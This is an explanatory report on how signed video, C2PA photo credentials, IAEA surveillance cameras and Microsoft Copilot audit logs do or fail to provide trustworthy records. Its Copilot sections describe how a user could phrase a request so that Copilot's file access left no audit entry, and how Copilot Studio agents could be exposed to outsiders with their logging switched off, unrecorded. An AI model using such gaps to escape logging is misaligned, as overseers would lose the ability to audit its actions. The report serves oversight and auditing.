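A person can still catch the replay by reading the signed date. In a white paper on its security hardware, Axis (2026) describes a court verifying when a video was recorded and by which camera. This works only if someone compares both details with the expected time and camera. Footage from an identical camera in the next corridor would also have valid signatures, and only the serial number would differ. The report from Axis' free checking tool includes the serial number, according to Axis' *Verify the authenticity of your media in seconds*.

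A recorder could easily check the time automatically on a live feed. It would read the signed time of each group as it arrives and raise an alarm if that time differed too much from its own clock. Signatures in the example would normally arrive a few seconds late, so a limit of 30 seconds would easily allow for the delay and still catch footage that was three days old. Both clocks would have to be right, because a camera whose clock is a day slow will sign the wrong date on genuine video.

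Signing would still have made the earlier demonstrations harder to carry out unnoticed. When the attackers copied the live clock onto looped footage in 2015, they changed the frames, so the fingerprints would no longer have matched. The old footage that Forescout's researchers got a recorder to accept in 2019 would have carried its true date, which an investigator could have found afterwards. Signing would have helped the guard on duty only if the recorder or the screen checked the signatures as the video came in.

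### Where the protection begins and ends

Under ONVIF's specification, a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the video since the camera signed it. In material for companies, ONVIF sometimes goes further and describes signing as proof that the video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. But the camera signs the video only after turning the sensor's raw data into a picture and compressing it. Costin's warning about malicious software that blurs faces or number plates inside the camera applies to this stage before signing. The camera would sign the blurred picture, and the player would report it as authentic.

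Secure hardware protects the secret key from theft, but it signs whatever document it receives and cannot check whether the pictures are true. An attacker who controlled the camera's software, as Heffner did in 2013, might get false video signed without learning the key. Axis tries to prevent this by building cameras that start only operating systems it has signed. That should stop someone installing a doctored system, but it may not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the genuine one while it is running. Valid signatures on false pictures have already been a problem for C2PA, a standard for photographs and other media whose developers formed a partnership with ONVIF in 2025.

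Under the specification, the camera also does not hash certain settings in the video data that players use to decode the video, because systems may legitimately move these settings or store them separately. ONVIF acknowledges that these settings can affect what the viewer sees and excludes them "until there is a solution".

The standard does not cover audio, although ONVIF plans to add it in a later version of the add-on. For now, someone could replace the sound in a recording of an argument and the video would still pass verification. The method also works only with H.264 and H.265, two widely used compression formats.

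Harmless changes can make a video fail verification just as forgery does. Levit confirmed in *Secure at the source* that video no longer counts as authentic after a cloud service removes noise or steadies the picture. The same would happen if a recorder compressed old footage again to save space, so an owner who wants to use signatures as evidence has to keep the original.

ONVIF also treats the removal of signatures as out of scope. The specification calls the ease of turning signed video into unsigned video an "obvious drawback", and mentions that signatures may be removed legitimately to reduce the amount of data once authenticity no longer matters. Removal would be hard to prevent anyway, since whoever holds a file can delete parts of it.

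### Cameras that do not sign and viewers that do not check

The verdict "not signed" could mean that an attacker removed the signatures, the exporting software dropped them, or the camera never made any. Axis asks developers to make sure their software keeps the signature frames through recording and export, so accidental loss is evidently a concern.

As long as most cameras do not sign their video, unsigned footage attracts no suspicion. A missing signature is suspicious only if the viewer knows that the camera had signing switched on that day. The owner would need a dated list of which cameras sign, preferably stored where an intruder on the camera network could not edit it.

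The default setting matters because many owners never change it. Axis' guide *Signed Video* gives the default as "no". Axis (2026) turned signing on by default in version 13.0 of its camera software, released on 11 November 2026. According to Axis' guide to software versions, the new default takes effect only after a factory reset, so a camera upgraded without a reset keeps its old setting. Axis will also support the previous version until the end of 2031, and it normally makes such changes only in its newest line. Many of its cameras could keep producing unsigned video for years, and owners who read that signing is now standard may not realise this.

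ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on (Release Candidate)* requires a conforming camera to be able to sign video, but does not require the manufacturer to ship it with signing turned on. A conforming recorder must be able to turn signing on and to receive the signed video with the information needed to verify it. The add-on does not require signature checking, which ONVIF leaves to the media player. A recorder could therefore meet the standard and still show a guard three-day-old footage without a warning.

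Anyone who wants to check a video needs the manufacturer's root certificate. ONVIF does not supply a trusted collection of these, so the software developer or the user has to install one for each manufacturer. The video includes the manufacturer's name, which helps the viewer find the certificate, but a forger can write any name there. Axis' free tool avoids this problem for Axis cameras. It runs in a web browser, works offline and never uploads the file, so a defence lawyer could use it without asking the camera's owner for help. Levit said ONVIF was considering its own player for use in court.

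Axis writes that signed video can be verified without proving the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled the file. But in a blog post on the release candidate, ONVIF (2026) describes signing as a supplement to that record, not a replacement. ONVIF's position is safer. Signatures can show that nobody altered the frames in a clip, but a court may also need to know who chose where the clip starts and ends, and whether the recorder still has the rest.

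## Nikon's revoked certificates and valid signatures on false pictures

In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The camera followed C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to photographs, video and other media. The standard is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group founded by Microsoft and Adobe that partnered with ONVIF in 2025.

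C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. A camera or an editing program collects some of these facts in a manifest, binds the manifest to the picture with a hash, and signs it. It can also request a signed timestamp from an outside service called a timestamping authority. Viewers know the result as Content Credentials and check it with a program called a validator. As with ONVIF's signatures, anyone can strip out the manifest, and C2PA does not prevent this. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a screenshot also loses the manifest.

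### The picture that the camera had not taken

Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. The update introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which issued certificates to cameras so they could sign their pictures. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators whose work depends on being trusted.

About a week later, Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera would sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel reported this on 4 September in *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Nikon confirmed the fault that day and suspended the service, according to the notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Over the following weeks, Horshack obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying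 an aeroplane. An ordinary camera function had let outside image data reach the signing step.

The signature on the pug picture was mathematically sound. Horshack had not stolen the secret key or found a weakness in the hash function. The camera was running Nikon's own software, so Axis' precaution of building cameras that start only approved operating systems would not have helped. A validator would correctly show that a certified Z6III had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since, even though the camera had never photographed a pug in a cockpit.

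A signing device signs whatever data reaches it, so whether a signed record is accurate depends on everything that happens before the signature. A harness could likewise sign a transcript containing a false tool result. The camera attacks of 2009 to 2019 deceived the camera's owner. In the Nikon case the owner could be the forger, because a photographer with a reason to fake a picture already has the signing device.

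A manifest can also contain false statements when the camera has no fault. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes files with a valid C2PA manifest that named a human author, while a hidden watermark in the pixels marked the same picture as AI-generated. Both checks passed because neither uses the other's result. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a disagreement as useful because it gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. But the disagreement is only found when someone runs both checks, and a forger can avoid it by using an image generator that adds no watermark.

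### Signing in the sensor

One response is to sign the picture earlier. In September 2026 Apple announced a Reference Image mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching provenance only after capture, which leaves them open to compromise at any point in the editing chain without the viewer being able to tell.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) explains how the mode works. He has argued for such features for more than a decade, worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, and was briefed by Apple before the launch. Each camera sensor generates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. When the photographer turns the mode on, the sensor signs its raw data before they leave the hardware, along with the earliest time the picture could have been taken. The phone's security chip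 signs the zoom and exposure settings, and the phone soon adds a latest possible time. If the two times are 14:02 and 14:09, the picture was taken within those seven minutes, so nobody can pass it off as one from another day.

If the photographer wants a viewable picture, the phone sends the raw data to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Image data that entered after the sensor, as in Nikon's camera, would have no sensor signature and should fail this check. But the viewer has to trust Apple's servers.

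The sensor still signs whatever light falls on it, including the light from a screen that shows the pug. Apple runs an AI model over the raw data to judge whether it looks like the output of Apple's sensors, and the company can revoke all the pictures from a sensor whose results drift too far. Gregory found nothing in Apple's technical paper that says whether this analysis also looks for photographs of screens. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers still pictures but not video.

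heise online's *Photo news* considers the problem of photographed screens exaggerated, because the credentials also record who took the picture, where and when. A photograph of the US president has more weight if a well-known agency photographer took it outside the White House than if a stranger took it in a small German town. That is reasonable for press photographs, but it relies on the photographer's reputation. A surveillance camera has no photographer, and its recorded location would be correct even if someone had put a screen in front of the lens.

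### Why revocation did not settle the matter

Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms that this meant every certificate so far. Honest photographers lost out too, because a genuine picture taken on 30 August could no longer serve as proof. When a key is stolen, people can still trust signatures made before the theft, but Nikon had no such earlier period because the fault was there from the first day.

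According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, after Nikon suspended the service, a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until it next connected to Nikon's online service, which would then remove the certificate. Only validators that checked whether the certificate was still valid would catch pictures signed in the meantime. The available tools included this check but did not run it by default. When Horshack turned it on, his false pictures failed validation.

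Nikon switched off its own online verification, but heise online reports that other checking sites kept accepting the pictures. A picture editor could therefore have received a false file after the revocation, checked it with a reputable tool and seen a valid result. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely available tool to make it check for revocation by default.

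There are sensible reasons to leave the revocation check off. Looking up a certificate usually requires an internet connection, and it can reveal to the issuer which pictures somebody is examining. But an offline tool, such as Axis' checker for surveillance video, cannot detect that a manufacturer recently revoked a certificate. It could at least show a notice that it had not checked for revocation, instead of just reporting the file as valid.

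The practical damage was probably small. Few people were using C2PA cameras, and heise online expected few false pictures to be in circulation. It suggested that camera makers test one another's software for such gaps before release, even if that delays launches.

Nikon's service still seems to be off. It was disabled as of 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon updated the Z6III's software on 14 October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include no repair to the signing function, and a search of news up to late November found no announcement of a restart. Other manufacturers have carried on. In May, Canon (2026) launched a C2PA service for news organisations that covers two of its camera models, starting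 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

### The 2026 formal analysis

Nikon's fault was in one company's product. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined whether the C2PA standard itself provides the guarantees claimed for it in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one works at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz runs a photo-analysis service and has published critical evaluations of C2PA since 2021, so he was not neutral on the subject, although the validity of a formal proof does not depend on who wrote it.

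The researchers studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and C2PA's programme for certifying products. They also modelled the core protocols mathematically and analysed the model with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that works out what can happen when an attacker interferes with the messages between the parties. If any of these outcomes breaks a security goal, the design is at fault, whichever company builds the product. The group had earlier applied formal methods to TLS, the protocol that secures websites, according to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*.

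They tested C2PA against two goals that it sets itself and three more that they consider essential.

| Goal | Set by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the signed claims are detectable | C2PA | Fails when a validator accepts a certificate known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Fails for the same reason |
| Signer and validator agree on the trusted time | The researchers | Fails in the formal model |
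| Validators give consistent results | The researchers | Fails among validators that conform to the standard |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Fails, because part of the file can change without detection |

The result on revocation matters most for the Nikon case. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's revocation rules were so weak that a validator could follow the standard and still accept a manifest signed with a certificate widely known to be compromised. They conclude that this weakness breaks all the security goals. The tools that accepted the pug picture may therefore have been following the standard.

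UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), an earlier summary of the work from February, says C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to the claims detectable. The later paper counts that goal among the failures. They can both be right if C2PA meets the goal while every key is safe but fails once a validator accepts a compromised key.

In the formal model, the signer and the validator agree on what a claim contains but not on its trusted timestamp, so the same claim can exist with two different times. Suppose a photographer signs a picture of a flooded street on Monday, and someone who wants to discredit it circulates a copy of the same claim with a timestamp from Thursday. Both copies appear valid, so a reader can no longer be sure that the picture existed before the water went down. The later timestamp would also complicate recovery from a stolen key. If the key was stolen on Wednesday,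 the genuine picture would look like one of the thief's forgeries.

The gap in file integrity exists because the manifest sits inside the file, and a file cannot easily contain a hash of itself. The signer therefore leaves part of the file, called the exclusion range, out of the hash. The researchers found that this allows changes that no validator will detect. ONVIF's decision not to hash certain video settings creates a similar gap.

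Inconsistent validators are a nuisance in a newsroom and could be worse in court, where each side might choose the tool that supports its case. Certification does not solve this. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme and found that it certified products without a technical review or defined requirements, although Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the programme as verifying that products meet the specification. Google's Pixel 10 phone had the highest assurance level on C2PA's list. The researchers agreed that it complied with the specification, but its first version left ordinary camera data, such as the exposure settings, out of the signed claims.

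The February summary criticises claims that do not state which version of the standard they follow, validators that may ignore malformed fields, and too many optional features in a long specification. It also recommends better handling of timestamps, revocations and lists of trusted certificates. Google adopted some of the suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, so some results for version 2.2 do not apply to newer products. A brief search found no published reply from C2PA to the paper.

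Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA does not yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable deployment. Their evidence supports this for a court or newspaper that would rely on the credentials alone. An editor who also knows the photographer and can ask for the original file is harmed less by a validator's error. None of the proposed changes to timestamps or revocation would have stopped the Z6III from signing the picture of the pug, because they all concern steps after the camera has accepted an image for signing.

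## Nuclear inspectors' cameras in plants run by the inspected state

In the Nikon case, the person holding the signing camera could also be the forger. Nuclear inspectors face a larger version of this problem because they leave their cameras in buildings owned by the people they are watching. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. By 2016 the IAEA was collecting data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors worldwide, and had more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

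A plant operator already controls the building, the electricity and the lighting, and often knows when the inspectors are coming, whereas a burglar must first get into the network. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter on inspection equipment, gives the example of a device that may have to work for three months without an inspector present. If it fails the day after the inspector leaves, the agency could lose three months of footage. The operator also has those three months to study the device undisturbed. An AI developer that holds the only copy of its logs has similar control over what an auditor sees.

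A government can also deny inspectors access to the footage, which a burglar can't do to a building's owner. It can keep inspectors out of the plant, or let them in and withhold the recordings.

### Defences in and around the camera

The IAEA's designers expect the operator to try replaying old footage. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories use the looped vault footage in the film *Ocean's Eleven* as their example of the threat in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a paper for a 2014 IAEA symposium. They explain that inspection cameras sign their images close to the sensor, inside a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it. To insert false data before signing, an operator would have to get into the housing or find a flaw in the camera's software. Some housings have optical fibres in their walls that break if someone cuts through.

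The IAEA's current model also has three layers of cryptographic protection, and batteries that can run it for long periods without the plant's electricity. It dates from 2010 and, according to *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, a paper on its successor, was expected to become obsolete from 2025. The new system should work for at least ten years after installation, so its cryptography has to withstand attacks that don't exist yet.

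| Defence | Effect | Property served |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the camera | Ties each image to one camera and exposes later changes | Authenticity and integrity |
| Housing that shows opening | Reveals that someone may have reached the key or the sensor | Authenticity and integrity |
| Batteries | Keep the camera recording if the plant's power goes off | Completeness |
| Sealed storage on site | Keeps the footage when the camera has no link to the IAEA in Vienna | Completeness and integrity |
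| Second camera with an overlapping view | Covers for a camera that fails, and shows anyone who interferes with it | Completeness and faithfulness |
| Unpredictable light shone on the scene | Exposes old footage, which lacks the current pattern | Freshness |
| Seals on equipment, and inspectors' visits | Let the agency compare the footage with the objects themselves | Faithfulness |

Encryption only keeps the footage secret, which doesn't help with any of the five properties. But it can make a host more willing to accept cameras in a sensitive plant.

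Because signing cannot detect a photograph in front of the lens, Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing several cameras so that each films another. Someone who blocks one camera would then appear in another's footage.

Inspectors can also use cameras to check what the operator declares. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government research centre, cameras at the points where an enrichment plant takes in and removes uranium can record every cylinder that passes. If the operator declares 40 cylinders in a month and the footage shows 41, inspectors can ask about the extra one. PNNL recommends at least two cameras in case one fails or something blocks its view. The second camera is less useful against a fire or a government order, which can disable every camera in the room at once.

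Replay is harder to rule out. Baldwin and colleagues point out that a clock on the wall is of little value because its owner can set it to any time. They propose shining small spots of light on the scene in a pattern the operator cannot predict, and having software check the images for it. The lamps can be part of the camera's own equipment, so the operator need not control them.

The researchers used lamps of four colours in their laboratory test. If each lamp were randomly on or off in every frame, an old frame would match the expected pattern by chance one time in 16, and five frames in a row would match about one time in a million. The camera showed a toolbox clearly through about two metres of extra optics, and people in the brightly lit room could see a blue spot of light on the toolbox with the naked eye. The researchers had not yet automated the detection, so they give no error rates.

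### The missing storage unit at Karaj

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually stopped carrying out its commitments. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, but it let the IAEA's cameras continue recording as long as the footage stayed in Iran. The agency hoped to view the footage if Iran returned to the deal. An Iranian law passed in December 2020 barred it from doing so until then, according to Iran International.

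Four of the cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the site on 23 June 2021, and Iran removed the cameras. The IAEA asked in July and again in August to see them. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the attack, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

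Two of the cameras looked intact, one was severely damaged, and the fourth was in pieces. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the first three and sealed them without examining them. The fourth camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains.

An Iranian official said that the attack had destroyed the storage device and that the IAEA should explain why it had not prevented such sabotage (Tasnim, *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the device had simply vanished (Arms Control Today, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). An explosion could have destroyed the device, but Iran had sole custody of the wreckage for more than ten weeks, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

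The inspectors could see that parts were missing, but signatures and seals could not recover what the missing unit had recorded. Some of the IAEA's equipment regularly sends data to Vienna, where a copy would have survived, but Iran had agreed to the recording only if the footage stayed in the country.

Iran gave several reasons for refusing to let the IAEA install new cameras. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said the cameras were no longer necessary because the other parties had broken the 2015 deal (The Pioneer, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). Iran's envoy Kazem Gharibabadi said Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation and the IAEA was not entitled to have monitoring equipment there (EA WorldView, 2021). Iran also alleged that the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras to plan the attack. The IAEA denied this, and Iran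 offered no evidence (Gambrell, 2021, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*).

In the meantime, the two sides agreed on 12 September that inspectors could service the cameras elsewhere and replace their storage media. Both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation would seal the recordings, so neither could open them without the other being able to tell. But two weeks later, Iran turned inspectors away at Karaj. The agency said in its report of 26 September 2021 that this was contrary to the agreement.

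In December, Iran agreed to new cameras after the IAEA offered to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample with inspectors present (IAEA, 2021). Iran could not open an installed camera without the agency's consent, according to the state news agency IRNA (2021). A government has reason to distrust a sealed device in a sensitive workshop. Examining a sample is a sensible way to address that, though the government still has to trust that the other cameras match it.

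By then, the workshop had gone about six months without cameras. The IAEA could not be certain that nobody had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime.

### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken account of what has happened to nuclear material or equipment since inspectors last verified it. Inspectors use cameras and seals to maintain this account between visits. If the account has a gap, they may be unable to fill it by returning and counting what they find.

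Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuge rotors at the start of January, and cameras show a workshop making 50 more each month until the end of March. The cameras are then off from April to June. At the usual rate, the workshop would make 150 rotors in those three months, bringing the total to 1,300, but it could make 350. The state could then declare 1,300 and hide the other 200 in a building the inspectors don't know about, and the inspectors' count would still match the expected total. The workshop's production records might help, but the state being inspected wrote them.

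Inspectors can sometimes learn more from a seal than from footage, because they can check a seal by looking at it if they can reach it, but they need permission to view footage. When Iran moved the machines from Karaj to Natanz in 2022, the IAEA knew that they were not operating because they were still under its seal. At a new workshop in Isfahan, the cameras were recording, but the agency could not confirm whether production had begun because Iran would not let it see the footage, according to International Crisis Group.

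In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove equipment not required by its safeguards agreement, the basic treaty arrangement for inspections. IAEA inspectors took down their own equipment, including 27 cameras, between 9 and 11 June and sealed it at each site. About 40 other cameras stayed in place, according to AVA Today's *Iran removes dozens of cameras, IAEA warns about consequences* (2022).

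Iran's description of the cameras was accurate, as the IAEA's own report of 9 June 2022 called them additional to those that the safeguards agreement required. Iran regarded them as voluntary measures under a deal that others had broken. The removal came amid a dispute over a resolution by the agency's board, which Iran's foreign ministry called "hasty and unbalanced" and said relied on false information from Israel (Nuclear Engineering International). The IAEA objected that without the cameras it could no longer have full confidence that Iran would declare every centrifuge it had made since February 2021.

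Grossi thought the agency might still manage if the cameras returned within three to four weeks. He called the window of opportunity "very, very small" in World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The cameras did not return in that time.

In its report of 7 September 2022, the IAEA set out what would have to happen if Iran returned to the deal. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the period without cameras, so much of the evidence for that period would come from Iran itself. Inspectors would have to check that the records were consistent, apply extra inspection measures, and find out whether the sealed footage from February 2021 to June 2022 was complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with what had existed before February 2021.

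By May 2025, before that summer's attacks on the main enrichment plants, the IAEA (2025) had concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts. The sealed footage could at best cover the months when the cameras were running, which left a gap of three years since their removal.

### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel began attacking several Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In a September 2025 report, the agency judged from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit centrifuge sites in Tehran and Isfahan. Inspectors had left sealed cameras and footage at sites in both cities in 2022, so some of the recordings may no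 longer exist.

The agency had now also lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium. Its estimate for 13 June 2025 included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA said its loss of knowledge about the uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the centrifuges. One likely reason for the difference is that inspectors had recently verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and could measure the uranium again if Iran presented it. If Iran presented 400 kilograms and said the rest was under rubble, inspectors would still have to establish whether that was true.

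Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on steps towards new inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution illegal and said the attacks had directly caused the halt in inspections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections*.

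By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the declared sites that the strikes had hit, but all of the others except one under construction. Iran argued that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

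On 28 February, Israel and the United States attacked again, and inspections stopped. Iran's fear of attack was clearly justified, but inspectors know just as little when danger causes a gap as when concealment does. The IAEA aims to be able to detect within a month whether a state has diverted about enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. By June 2026 it had been unable to verify Iran's stock for nearly a year, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

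Iran also worries about what happens to the information inspectors collect. In November 2026 it objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect confidentiality, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026). It could point to an incident in May 2025, when two inspectors took pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna. The agency regretted the mistake and returned the pages but denied any breach of confidentiality, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

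The IAEA can watch Iranian nuclear sites by satellite, and Iran can't switch the satellites off. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran replied that the site had come under attack. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying or whether the uranium was still in the tunnels.

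By mid-November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran said it would resume full inspections when conditions allowed.

The agency has become "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the attacks began. They have never been inside, and as of June 2026 the agency did not know exactly where the plant was. The agency has no earlier inspection to compare with what it eventually finds there.

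## Missing entries in Microsoft Copilot's audit logs, and what the law requires of AI logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers questions using a company's own files. Until August 2025, it could report what a file contained without the audit log showing which file it had read. Companies that used Copilot had no warning that these entries were missing. The IAEA, by contrast, knew exactly when its footage stopped in 2022, when inspectors took down their cameras in Iran.

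### An answer without a file name

According to Microsoft's documentation, each use of Copilot should create an audit record that identifies the user, the time, and every file, email or other item Copilot accessed to answer. If an employee leaves for a competitor, security staff might search these records to see whether she went through the customer list first. A hospital may need them to show who has seen a patient's file.

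While Pistachio, a security company, was developing a product that used the log, its chief technology officer, Zack Korman, noticed on 4 July 2025 that some accesses were missing. He then found that a user could deliberately cause this omission for any file by phrasing an ordinary request in a certain way. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman warns that employees could also have caused gaps by accident, so a company's log might be wrong even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

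Copilot can use only what the signed-in user is allowed to read, so the flaw did not give anyone access to additional files. It mainly helped insiders, or someone who had taken over an employee's account, read permitted files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log.

Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the log empty, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes file access without an entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), written for people who administer Microsoft's software, says the log had an entry for the conversation, but the entry lacked the file's name. In that case, an investigator could tell when an employee had asked Copilot something, but not which file the answer came from.

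Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft's status page still showed its engineers trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish his findings from the 18th. Office 365 IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, and the audit record listed the files correctly.

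Microsoft could have acted much sooner. Korman learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year before him. Bargury described it in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Anyone who followed the talk had about twelve months to exploit the problem.

### Microsoft's decision not to notify customers

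Software companies usually give a serious flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security staff use to track vulnerabilities. Microsoft declined to issue one for the Copilot flaw. It does not seem to have published a statement about the case, so this account of its position relies on the messages that Korman quotes.

Microsoft first told Korman that it issues CVE numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE number. Korman accepts that this explanation fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. According to heise online, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for flaws in its cloud services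 even when customers need not act, but only if the flaws were critical.

In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. This is harder to defend than the missing CVE number, because fixing Copilot did not repair the records it had already written. Many other flaws require nothing from customers after an automatic fix. But a company that had cleared an employee in a leak investigation that spring, because the log named no sensitive file, would have had reason to reopen the case without any way of knowing it. Korman raises a similar concern about organisations that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

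Pistachio sells security products and benefits from the publicity, but the independent test by Office 365 IT Pros and Bargury's earlier talk make the flaw itself hard to doubt. Its consequences are unknown. None of these accounts describes anyone using it to steal information, but an investigator would first look for evidence of such a theft in the same defective log.

Companies may also have mixed feelings about complete logs. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave, which points out that if records show Copilot consulted certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. Copilot may briefly open many files while searching for an answer, so a thorough log could make a lawsuit much more expensive.

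### Unrecorded changes in Copilot Studio

Two weeks after the Copilot fix, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found another gap, this time in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI agents. The missing entries concerned changes to the agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's audit log omitted four kinds of administrative action:

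| Unrecorded action | What an administrator could miss |
|---|---|
| Changing how users prove who they are | Someone has opened the agent to anonymous outsiders |
| Changing the agent's own conversation logging | Nobody is recording what the agent is asked any more |
| Sharing the agent | Employees who should not have the agent can use it |
| Publishing a new version | Any of these changes has taken effect |

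Together, these gaps meant that someone with permission to edit an agent could have exposed company data to outsiders and turned off the record of the conversations, without either change appearing in the audit log. Microsoft's separate log of Copilot conversations would not have filled the gap, because it covers only signed-in users.

The researchers had noticed during other work that some expected events were missing from the log. To find out how many, they created a new agent and performed actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged. After half an hour, only two events related to Copilot Studio had appeared. They waited a full day in case the rest were late, then compared their actions with the log.

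Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too and had fixed all four kinds of event by 5 October. Datadog had also reported a fifth kind, but Microsoft decided it was working as intended and changed the documentation to match. That decision may well have been correct, but it shows a weakness in this way of testing, because the vendor writes both the log and the list of what the log should contain.

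In November Datadog found that two of the four, changes to authentication and to conversation logging, were unreliable again. Microsoft developed another fix in January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but on 10 March Knowles reported that it persisted.

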